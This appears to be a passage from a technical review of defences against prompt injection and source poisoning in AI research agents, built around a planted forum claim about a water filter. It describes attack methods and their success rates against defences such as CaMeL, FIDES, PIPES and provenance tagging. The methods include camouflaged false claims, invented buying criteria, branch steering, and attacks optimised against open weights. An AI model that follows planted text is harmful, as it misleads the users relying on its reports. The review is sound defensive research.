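| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% / 94.4% | 22.2% / 75.0% | 21.1% / 72.2% |
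| Markers around the document | 6.7% / 96.1% | 23.3% / 68.3% | 20.0% / 73.3% |
| Task repeated after the document | 8.9% / 95.6% | 22.2% / 75.6% | 20.0% / 73.3% |
| Document rewritten | 4.4% / 97.2% | 10.0% / 87.2% | 3.3% / 78.3% |
| Document rewritten and marked | 3.3% / 91.1% | 10.0% / 85.6% | 5.6% / 73.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% / 77.8% | 24.4% / 64.4% | 20.0% / 64.4% |

Rewriting was the only single defence that clearly helped all three models. Markers cut successful attacks on Claude Haiku from 13 to 6, a drop small enough to be chance. They didn't help Llama, which Pai attributes to its weaker ability to follow instructions. Pai calls the markers spotlighting, but they are closest to delimiting, the version that Hines and colleagues advise against. The study therefore provides little evidence about datamarking or encoding.

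Gemini's results show the other main limit of marking text as data. Markers cut the success rate of blunt commands from 38.9% to 11.1% but barely affected camouflaged passages. A model can reject every instruction in marked text and still treat a false statement there as true, because the statement contains no instruction to reject.

Rewriting helped with camouflaged passages because it removed some of their authoritative tone. But a careful rewrite preserves facts, and the claim that an independent laboratory measured 99% lead removal would look like a fact. In the financial tasks, 13.3% of camouflaged attacks on Llama still succeeded after rewriting. The rewriting model also has to read the original page, so a planted instruction could mislead it too. A generator that receives only the rewrite cannot quote the source exactly.

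Rewriting requires one extra model call per document, which Pai estimates adds $0.001–0.003 and one to two seconds. For a research agent that reads 200 pages, that would add $0.20–0.60. Claude Haiku rewrote the documents, judged whether attacks had succeeded and served as one of the three agents, so a separate judge would make the comparison more convincing.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

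Most of these results come from fixed benchmarks, which use the same attack texts against every defence. A high attack success rate proves that a defence is weak, but a low rate shows only that those texts failed. A real attacker who sees an attempt fail can write another.

In the Meta-SecAlign experiments, fixed attacks against the trained Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 0.5% of the time on one set of simple text tasks. The rate on the same set was 47.1% when Chen and colleagues optimised the planted text against the trained model itself. That attack requires the model's internal weights, which anyone can download for an open model but not for a closed one. The researchers note that attacks based on search and reinforcement learning can also beat the defence.

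Human attackers can adapt to a model's defenses without seeing its weights. The updated GPT-5-Mini resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection, up from 44% before training. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack it on simple rule-keeping tasks, with a bonus for success. About 0.4% of attempts worked, but the attackers made about 52 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% before the training. The tasks differed from those in the fixed test, so persistence may not fully explain why people succeeded where the fixed attacks failed.

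Fixed tests can also be misleading about which defences are worth adding. On fixed benchmarks, a second model that checked the trained GPT-5-Mini's replies gave little or no benefit. Against the paid attackers, the same kind of check reduced successful attacks from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks. That difference alone could be due to chance, but the check also slowed an automated attacker that learned from its failures.

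Even among fixed tests, attack success rates can vary widely. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo, where the attacker usually wants the agent to misuse a tool, and 52.6% of the time on SEP, which hides an extra instruction in text the model is supposed to process. Turning a forum thread into a buyer's guide is closer to the SEP task.

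## Experiments on recording sources and their lineage

Marking a forum thread as data does not address the Tarnwell claim. The main alternative is to record where each claim came from and how the agent found it, so that a figure supported only by one anonymous comment carries less weight. The methods differ in which of the earlier questions they help answer: who published the text, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is true.

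### Leaving out sites that anyone can edit

The simplest method is *source exclusion*, which drops every page from certain websites before a model reads it. It relies only on who published the text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, who ran the forum-poisoning experiments, blocked eight user-generated sites in Co-STORM and compared its reports on all 176 questions with and without the block. Text planted on a blocked site cannot reach the agent, so the comparison measured what the reports lose when those sites are excluded.

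Co-STORM did not search for replacements. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports contained 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. A model that rated the reports from 1 to 5 gave them an average of 4.26, down from 4.30. The measured loss is small, although the paper's abstract states that blocking these sites degrades the reports. The researchers warn that the ratings mostly reflect the writing ability of the model that produced the reports. The ratings might therefore not fall when a report omits owners' complaints about leaking water filters, which a buyer would probably want to know about.

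A blocklist also misses unlisted editable sites and compromised pages on other sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov cite an estimate by Mochizuki and colleagues that outsiders could easily alter 7–30% of the sources cited by three AI models with web search. Mochizuki and colleagues suggest choosing sources by how hard they are to alter. This is more precise than blocking whole sites, but it doesn't show whether a particular page is true.

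### Screening the text instead of the source

A pipeline could keep forum pages and try to find the planted text in them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compared 300 forum snippets containing planted text with 300 honest ones of similar length. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so a perplexity filter that rejected improbable text would discard honest posts first. Even when fluent text was treated as suspicious instead, the best of three measures ranked a planted snippet as more suspicious than an honest one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

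A language model could also judge each snippet. The researchers estimated that this would increase model calls by 7–11% if it covered only user-generated pages, and by 33–61% if it covered every page. They did not measure how many planted snippets it would catch.

The researchers also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, poisoned reports had an average similarity of 0.86–0.89 to clean reports on the same question. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72–0.80. The poisoned reports did not stand out by this measure, but the clean pairs generally answered different questions, which would make them less alike anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. In practice, an operator would also not have a known clean report to compare with.

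### Scoring authority

A pipeline can give some sources more weight instead of excluding others. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) did this for pipelines that summarise cyberattack reports. It adapted PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

Security reports seldom link to one another, so Jia and colleagues had a language model infer the links. For each pair of similar documents, the model estimated how far the newer one continued the older one's discussion, from 0 to 1. The program then treated the newer document as citing the older one with that weight. In a collection of n documents, the authority of document i is

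A(i) = 0.15 ÷ n + 0.85 × Σⱼ [A(j) × w(j, i) ÷ W(j)],

where w(j, i) is the weight of document j's citation of i, and W(j) is the total weight of all j's citations. For example, among 300 documents, one that nothing cites scores 0.0005. If a document with a score of 0.01 cites it and one other document equally, its score rises to 0.00475.

The program then lowers the scores of older documents, adds credit for the authors' earlier work and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. When a user asks a question, the pipeline retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest authority.

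The score improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases on a standard set of questions with one to five poisoned documents each. Jia and colleagues also tried five questions about hacker groups, with ten poisoned passages per question. The pipeline answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only poisoned passages. They report no results for these questions without the score, so its effect on them is unclear.

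In a separate example, closer to the Tarnwell claim, an attacker's blog post described a web domain as harmless before anyone else had written about the domain. The pipeline repeated the claim without the score, but replied that it did not know when the score was included. RobustRAG's voting method could have let such a claim through, since no other page had an answer.

However, an honest first report also scores low. A laboratory that published the first real test of a new water filter would look much like the inventor of a fake one, unless its earlier work had earned it credit. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often the score suppresses genuine new reports.

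Authority scoring mainly addresses who published a document, by estimating the standing of the document and its author. It does not detect alteration, and it uses agreement from later documents as a substitute for truth. An attacker could create that agreement by adding more documents, but Jia and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know about the score. Luo and colleagues add that the method fails when an attacker edits a page that already has high authority. This is a practical concern because Wikipedia was the highest-scoring correct source for two of the five hacker-group questions.

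### Signed origin records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's history. Compatible software records where a file came from and how it has changed. It then adds a cryptographic hash, which is a code that no longer matches if the content changes, and signs the record with a private key. A recipient's software can check the hash, the signature, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

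This gives strong evidence of whether a file was altered after signing, but not of earlier changes. It gives more limited evidence of who published the file, because the key belongs to the software or device that processed it, and the core standard leaves the identity of people and organisations to extensions. C2PA states that the records do not establish whether content is true.

The standard is best known for images and video, but it also covers text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, lists three methods for embedding the signed record: invisible characters in plain text, comment blocks in structured text, and tags in web pages. If a research agent strips invisible characters to remove hidden instructions, it would also strip a record embedded by the first method. And if the agent copies only one sentence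 from a signed page into its notes, the judge cannot check that sentence against a hash of the whole page.

When someone combines several files into a new one, the new file's record can list them as *ingredients*. A buyer's guide could list the forum thread this way. The record usually does not include the ingredients themselves, so the software checks each one when adding it and stores the result. Anyone who reads the guide later has to rely on that check.

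Signing is optional and people can remove the records, so a pipeline that accepted only signed pages would lose every honest page whose publisher does not sign. It could still accept the Tarnwell comment. If the forum signed its pages automatically, it would sign the comment along with the rest of the page, and the signature would show only that the page came from the forum's software and had not changed since.

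Luo and colleagues suggest downloading each unsigned cited page again from a different network location and comparing the copies, which could reveal cloaking. Of the 34 studies they coded, 14 evaluate a defence, but none tests whether signed origin records make research agents harder to manipulate.

### Tracing which page prompted a search

Luo and colleagues proposed *provenance tagging*, a type of *lineage label* that records how the agent came to read a page. It addresses their agenda-seeding attack, which relies on an invented buying criterion.

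Before each follow-up search, the program checks whether the query depends on a named concept, such as an acronym or a capitalised phrase. If that concept appears on only one website among the pages read so far, the program tags the query. Any page that the agent first finds through a tagged query carries a label into the notes and the report-writing stage. Under its instructions, the agent must not let a claim or criterion decide the conclusion if only labelled pages support it.

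The reasoning is that a search for an invented concept will mostly return pages that mention it, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it matters. If the Tarnwell comment led the agent to a fake laboratory report, the label would show that connection. This helps determine whether the two sources are independent, but it does not establish who wrote either page, whether anyone altered them, or whether the figure is true.

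Luo and colleagues compared tagging with three other defences in the sandbox they had used for the attack. The table combines results for Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each figure is based on 160 runs. The last column shows results for a version of the attack in which a second website introduces the invented criterion.

| Defence | Attacker's product picked | Right product picked under attack | Right product picked without attack | Attacker's product picked, second site added |
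|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 18.8% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | Not tested |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | Not tested |
| Verification prompting | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 17.5% |

Injection detection used a model to find and discard pages that tried to give an AI instructions. It caught every page with a planted instruction and discarded no honest pages. But it had no effect on the invented criterion, which involved no instruction, and it increased the text the models processed by about 69%.

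Verification prompting instructed the agent to cross-check its sources and rely only on claims supported by several independent sources. It more than halved the attack's success rate, mostly by making the agent more reluctant to choose anything. Without an attack, the agent recommended no product in 12.5% of runs, which accounts for most of its lost accuracy. Under attack, it recommended nothing in 22.5% of runs and picked the right product less often than with no defence. If someone has time to finish the guide, an editor might still prefer a guide with no recommendation to one with a wrong recommendation.

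Provenance tagging prevented 8 of the 32 wrong picks and introduced no new ones. It barely increased the amount of text processed, and its false-tagging rate was 3.8%. But it activated in only 21.2% of attacked runs. The original attack already used three websites, and once the agent had read about the criterion on two of them, the program no longer treated it as coming from a single site.

An attacker can exploit this rule. When Luo and colleagues replaced one of the planted pages with a second buying guide, on another website, that introduced the criterion, tagging prevented only 2 of 30 wrong picks. The program counted the two websites as separate sources even though the same attacker controlled both, and setting up another website costs little. Luo and colleagues suggest better evidence of independence, including links between publishers, pages' editing histories and the dates when a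 claim first appeared.

### Keeping searches close to the question

*Query anchoring* is meant to stop planted pages from diverting the research. Luo and colleagues measured how similar each follow-up search was in meaning to the user's question and discarded searches that scored below a threshold. This reduced the share of runs that searched for the invented criterion from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product won just as often.

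One reason is that the planted searches were reasonably close to the question. Their median similarity was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for ordinary follow-up searches, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The threshold removed only 39.2% of searches that named the criterion, and it also removed 9.1% of ordinary ones. Another reason is that in many runs, the first round of searches had already returned the attacker's pages, before there were any follow-up searches to discard.

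Pan and colleagues had more success with a different version. Their defence puts the user's original question back into the prompt whenever the agent lists subtasks, and again when it extracts findings and proposes further questions. It discards no searches. In a test on 10 questions with five planted documents each, the contamination score, their weighted share of planted claims, fell from 38.5% to 18.3%.

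| Defence tested by Pan and colleagues | Contamination score | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Perplexity filter | 29.3% | 0.497 |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 0.489 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.506 |
| Restating the original question | 18.3% | 0.617 |

Report quality rose because restating the question kept the agent on topic, which the quality measure rewards. The same effect may explain why anchoring worked better here than in the sandbox. In the nuclear fusion example, the planted documents drew the agent towards an unconventional technology called sonofusion, whereas even an invented buying criterion for power stations is already relevant to a question about which power station to buy.

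The two studies also measured different outcomes. A report can contain less planted material and still recommend the attacker's product. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it was measured on only 10 questions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could word planted documents more like the original question. Anchoring records nothing about a source, so it can't be used to determine who published the source, whether it was altered or whether it is true.

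### Labelling each part of a page

PIPES, the screening method by Kariyappa and colleagues, labels each part of a page separately, so an article and the comments below it can have different labels. It removes a part if its content doesn't fit what that part should contain or contradicts a more trusted source.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. The platform rates one restaurant 4.5 and another 3.9, but the second restaurant's owner uses its editable descriptive tags to claim a rating of 4.9. An agent that believes this claim will order from the wrong restaurant, even though the claim contains no command. PIPES removes the claim because tags should describe the food and because a restaurant has no authority to change the platform's ratings.

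For structured data such as this listing, developers write the rules for each field in advance. Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so PIPES infers what they should contain from the agent's recent activity. For example, if the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, PIPES expects a code from GitHub's address.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 195 attacks involving deliveries, shopping, travel, software and everyday tasks. The attacker could change one part of one response and had ten attempts. After each failure, it saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. This makes it a demanding *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The table gives averages over six equally weighted groups of tasks.

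| Defence | Gemma 4 31B: attack success / utility | GPT-5.6 Luna: attack success / utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 90.6% | 21.6% / 84.0% |
| PromptArmor: remove suspected injections | 33.7% / 91.2% | 10.7% / 83.6% |
| Review each proposed action | 21.0% / 82.5% | 14.8% / 76.2% |
| DRIFT: restrict actions and remove injections | 11.4% / 83.1% | 7.1% / 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% / 92.5% | 1.1% / 86.5% |

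PIPES stopped more attacks than the alternatives without reducing average utility. However, Gemma both generated the attacks and ran the defence, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often. The experiments did not include coordinated changes to several parts or sources. They also tested whether agents took the wrong actions, whereas the main risk in a research pipeline is a misleading report.

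PIPES identifies the publisher in more detail than a page-level label does, because it records who controls each part and what that person may establish. It does not check whether values are true, so a false value passes if it comes from the expected source, fits its place and contradicts nothing more trusted.

PIPES could remove the Tarnwell comment if the editor had asked for certified test results, because a forum user cannot establish a certified result. If the editor had asked for owners' experiences instead, a comment about lead removal would look normal. PIPES also needs the start and end of the comment to be marked. In the tests, a program split each web page into parts based on the page's structure and left any text it did not recognise in one general block.

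### What a useful record contains

Lineage labels require a fuller record than a list of cited pages. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on tracing what agents do, describes such a record with three elements. *Evidence units* are the things an agent reads or produces, such as pages, notes and claims. *Execution units* are its steps, such as searches and downloads. *Typed relations* specify how these units are connected, for example that a claim came from a page or that a page supports a claim.

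In the water-filter pipeline, the evidence units would include the forum thread, the supposed laboratory's page, the research notes and the sentence in the guide. The execution units would include the first search, the follow-up search for the laboratory test and the writing of the notes. The relations would show that the thread prompted the follow-up search, which returned the laboratory's page.

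Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it. A citation list records only support. If the guide cites both the thread and the laboratory's page for the 99% figure, a reader sees two sources that agree. A record that includes influence also shows that one source led to the other, which is the information provenance tagging uses.

Wang and colleagues label a connection between a page and a claim a *candidate* link when a record shows that text from the page reached the claim, but nobody has established that the page supports it. The label would prevent the pipeline from treating every page that contributed words to the guide as evidence for it.

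They also recommend recording how each relation entered the record and how well the record is protected against changes. A program's log of a download, for instance, is better evidence that the download happened than a model's later account of its own work. Few of the works they reviewed report records that would reveal tampering, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from source to final claim. They started with 15 chosen works and followed citations, so they may have missed systems or benchmarks that fill these gaps.

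## Formal guarantees for labels enforced by the program

The lineage labels that Luo and colleagues tested, like markers around outside text, depend on the model to follow them. *Information-flow control* enforces labels in ordinary program code instead. The program labels every value, works out the label of anything computed from it, and blocks certain actions when an input has the wrong label. A model that follows a planted instruction can still request a forbidden action, but the program won't carry it out.

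### How a label travels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted the method to AI agents at Microsoft. In its simplest version, every value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a new value receives the *join* of its inputs' labels, written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used, so the program gives each response the join of the labels of everything the model received. A single untrusted input therefore *taints* the response, and summarising or rephrasing that input does not remove the taint.

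A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written a value, and the join combines the lists. The label on notes based on the editor's request and the forum thread would list the editor and the forum's users, and using a page from the supposed laboratory would add the page's owner. The same method can protect secrets, using labels that list who may read a value. *SPA* (2026) gives an example with both kinds of label, in which mixing a private, trusted report with an untrusted search taints an agent's plan.

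In the water-filter pipeline, the two-label version works like this:

| Value | Computed from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's request | The editor's own words | Trusted |
| Forum thread | An outside website | Untrusted |
| Research notes | The request and the thread | Untrusted |
| Draft guide | The operator's instructions and the notes | Untrusted |
| Judge's verdict | The rubric and the draft | Untrusted |
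| Address of the page to update | The request alone | Trusted |

Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy. A strict policy would allow the publishing tool to run only if all its inputs were trusted. That would block every guide based on the open web, including the Tarnwell guide. A more practical policy requires a trusted decision to publish and a trusted address, but accepts untrusted text for the body. Costa and colleagues suggest the same division for messages, where the recipient must be trusted but the text may come from a web search. Under this policy, the planted comment can't make the pipeline overwrite a different page, but the guide can still include the claim that Tarnwell removes 99% of lead.

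An ordinary research agent cannot satisfy even the practical policy because it reads the thread into the same context it uses to choose its next action. Every later request is therefore untrusted, including a request to publish at the address the editor gave. In tests by Costa and colleagues on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, enforcing their policies cut an ordinary agent's utility from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

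*Trident* (2026), which presents a newer defence, explains why this *label creep* is worse for agents than for conventional programs. When a conventional program checks an untrusted value, that value affects control flow only until the end of the branch that depends on it. If an agent makes a new decision after every observation, the effect never ends, so the agent's labels only rise.

### Keeping the planner away from the text

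One way to avoid label creep is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a *privileged* model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model, which reads that text but cannot call tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answers under names, and the privileged model refers to them by name without seeing their contents.

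For the buyer's guide, the privileged model could plan to fetch the thread and store it as `page_1`, have the quarantined model write a guide, `guide_1`, from `page_1`, and publish `guide_1` at the editor's address. Only the quarantined model sees the planted instruction. This gives the pipeline *control-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted content cannot add steps or tool calls to the plan set by the user's request. The quarantined model may still follow the instruction and rank Tarnwell first, since that changes the contents of `guide_1` but not the plan.

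Isolation also doesn't protect the inputs to each step. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. An attacker can plant a post that gives their own address as Bob's, and the agent will then follow the planned steps but send the message to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap, and Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in the two-model pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An *interpreter* runs the program line by line and calls the tools. To get information from a web page or email, the program calls the quarantined model like a function and gets back a structured value, such as an address.

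The interpreter tags each value with *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it. (Hardy's capabilities instead authorised access to a file.) Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tool, its inputs and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call. In the example of Bob's address, the capabilities record that the recipient came from a chat message, so the policy can block the call.

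CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, which makes some requirements hard to express, such as that the judge must approve every guide before publication. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan against these ordering rules before any tool runs. If a plan could break a rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the model can repair the plan.

### Letting a small answer through

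A planner that receives no information from outside text cannot adjust its plan in response. FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, gives the planner limited information from that text. The planner chooses one step at a time, and the program hides a tool's result only if showing it would taint the planner's context. To get information from a hidden result, the planner sends a question to a quarantined model and fixes the form of the answer in advance.

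The label then records the data's form as well as its source. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can allow an action based on an untrusted yes or no while still rejecting one based on untrusted free text. In the water-filter pipeline, the planner could ask whether the thread mentions a laboratory test and look for the test if the answer is yes.

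Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed them. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. In these counts, they excluded cases they judged harmless, including some in which planted text changed only what the agent wrote. Such changes are the main danger for a buyer's guide. With its checks on, FIDES completed 41–59% of tasks, depending on the category, about eight points more on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies.

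The judge in the water-filter pipeline also gives a restricted answer. After reading an untrusted draft, it returns one bit, approve or reject. If the policy allows publishing based on that bit, an attacker who hijacks the judge can turn a rejection into an approval, but still cannot choose another page or tool. Restricting the answer limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose from, but approval, the outcome the attacker wants, is still one of them.

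### What the proof covers

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) turned the idea into a theorem in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on, and proved a form of *noninterference* for it. If two runs start out identical except for their untrusted inputs, such as the forum thread with and without the Tarnwell comments, anything the program labels trusted comes out the same in both.

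Language models choose their words partly at random, so "the same" has to refer to probabilities. There is also an exception for runs that never finish, because untrusted text can trigger a check that stops the program. Let μ(q) be the probability that the first run finishes with trusted results q, and ν(q) the same probability for the second run. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, with

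μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

If both runs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, which is possible only if both equal ω, so the untrusted text had no effect on the trusted results. Otherwise the difference is limited by how often the runs fail to finish:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2,

where d₁ and d₂ are the shares of unfinished runs. If 10% of runs stop early without the comments and 20% with them, the trusted results can differ by at most 15 percentage points.

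Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in the proof checker Lean, for the same interpreter that calls the model. The theorem holds however the model behaves, so even a completely hijacked model cannot get past the checks. It assumes that developers label every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. It also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for tools that act on the outside world.

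Labels must also stay attached to content when it is stored. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that a planted rule saved in an agent's memory may return in a later session as trusted guidance. *Trident* avoids this by treating everything earlier agent runs wrote as untrusted.

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found several gaps in how it tracks labels. One concerns branches that do not run. If a secret decides whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's label only when the change happens. Otherwise, the variable remains public even though its value now reveals the secret. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text also made the value trusted, which matters more for a text pipeline. A program that built a guide by filling in a template could lose the untrusted label.

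### When the user tells the agent to obey a document

Some tasks require an untrusted value to become trusted. LLMbda has an explicit command for this, called *endorsement*, which a reviewer can find in the code. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted influence but not the protection of secrets.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent writes a plan and debugs it on artificial data, which contains none of the attacker's text, before running the plan on the real accounts. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, the agent completed 75% of tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. These completion rates come from 16 tasks, each run three times, so their margins of error are around 20 points or more.

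In 97 of the test's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so keeping the planner from reading the untrusted text was generally enough to stop the attack.

Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. A flow rule can block every payment that depends on the file, which makes the task impossible, or it can endorse the contents, which lets the attacker choose the payment. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the attack failed, but utility without attacks fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

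*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe authorises its steps within the scope of that task. This gives the program a rule for what the recipe may do, but the user still has to set the scope. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should describe the instruction if the user wanted a summary, but can treat it as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A label showing where the instruction came from is the same in both cases.

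A user's broad delegation can even defeat the separation between planner and text. When a user asked for a file's instructions to be followed precisely, CaMeL, running without its policies, wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file. Because the plan already included every possible step, two attacks succeeded without adding one. An editor who asked the water-filter pipeline to rank filters "by whatever method the forum recommends" would give the forum's users similar freedom over the ranking.

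### What the protection costs

Chang and colleagues compared CaMeL with several other defences on 40 office tasks from AgentDojo. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original attacks without any defence, so the researchers had another model write a harder variant of each. The new attacks took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the user's topic, and were designed to change what the agent wrote or entered instead of adding an action.

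| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 40 variants | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no defence | 7 | 17.5% |
| CaMeL | 1 | 2.5% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspected instructions | 3 | 7.5% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier that detects them | 3 | 7.5% |
| MELON, which compares behaviour with and without the user's task | 8 | 20% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, a different model trained to resist injection | 7 | 17.5% |

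CaMeL did best on security, but it beat PromptArmor by only two of 40 cases (5 percentage points), and 40 cases are too few to firmly establish that lead. The difference in utility is much clearer: under attack, CaMeL completed 27.5% of the users' tasks, compared with 40% for DeBERTa and 90% for PromptArmor. An operator who chose CaMeL would give up most of the pipeline's output for an uncertain security advantage. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

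A much larger test suggests that some of CaMeL's loss in performance comes from asking a model to write a working program. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. With eight of the models, CaMeL's final program failed to run in more than 15% of attempts, and with the worst model it failed in 68%.

The CapLite design requires less of the model. A planner that sees only the user's request commits to a list of actions that change something, such as sending or paying. Another component then reads whatever it needs. Before each committed action, a program checks that the recipient, amount or other target appears in the request. If it doesn't, CapLite asks the user to confirm.

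The table shows averages over the 15 models. Each defence faced 13,935 attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent: model writes a permission policy | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard: model plans a graph of tool calls | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT: model writes a plan and a checklist | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
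| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite completes about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens, but when there is no attack, it completes fewer than half as many as the undefended agent. Its plans can't repeat a step for every item in a list or branch on what the agent finds, and the small models often left out a necessary action. Two of the larger Gemma models wrote CaMeL programs more reliably and completed more tasks with CaMeL than with CapLite.

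CapLite's perfect score also depends on which attacks count. Xu and colleagues left out 20 AgentDojo cases for each model in which the attacker wanted only a certain sentence in the agent's final answer. CapLite does not defend against these attacks because they involve no action. It also does not restrict the text of a message that the user asked the agent to send. An attacker who wants a guide to recommend Tarnwell needs this kind of influence over text.

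The two studies' figures for CaMeL's utility under attack, 27.5% and 27.2%, are similar largely by coincidence, since the studies used different tasks, attacks and models. *Trident* reports that CaMeL completed 46.4% of AgentDojo's full set of tasks under attack with GPT-4.1 and 50.8% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Research plans that depend on the reading

In most AgentDojo tasks, an agent can decide what to do before it reads anything. Research tasks rarely allow this, because what the agent reads on one page determines what it should search for next. *Trident* measures the consequences of this dependence with ReplanInject, a set of 45 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on outside content. For example, in one task a user asks the agent to deal with whatever a caterer's email requests.

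With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of these tasks and FIDES 4.4%, while an undefended agent completed about 86%. In almost half of CaMeL's runs, with and without attacks, a policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. FIDES did much better when a user could approve blocked actions, completing 36.6% of tasks under attack with GPT-4.1 and 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in most of these runs its planner read free text based on untrusted data, so the user's judgement was the only check on what followed.

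A planner could instead write a branch for every situation it expects. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their version of CaMeL writes the whole plan before seeing anything. Its plans have about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

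An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could still use false information to influence which branch ran. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because the plan said to dismiss cookie notices. If a research plan said "if a page mentions a laboratory test, look for the test", whoever wrote the Tarnwell comment could steer the agent in the same way.

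*Trident* is designed for tasks where outside text must influence the plan, and it limits how much. Its planner never sees untrusted text, only answers from fixed lists, and the program counts each answer against a budget measured in bits. Suppose one answer identifies which of five known filters the thread recommends, if any, and another indicates whether the thread mentions a test. The answers have 6 × 2 = 12 possible combinations, or about 3.6 bits. An attacker can use them to steer the agent into at most 12 different courses of action, ignoring feedback such as error messages, which has a separate budget.

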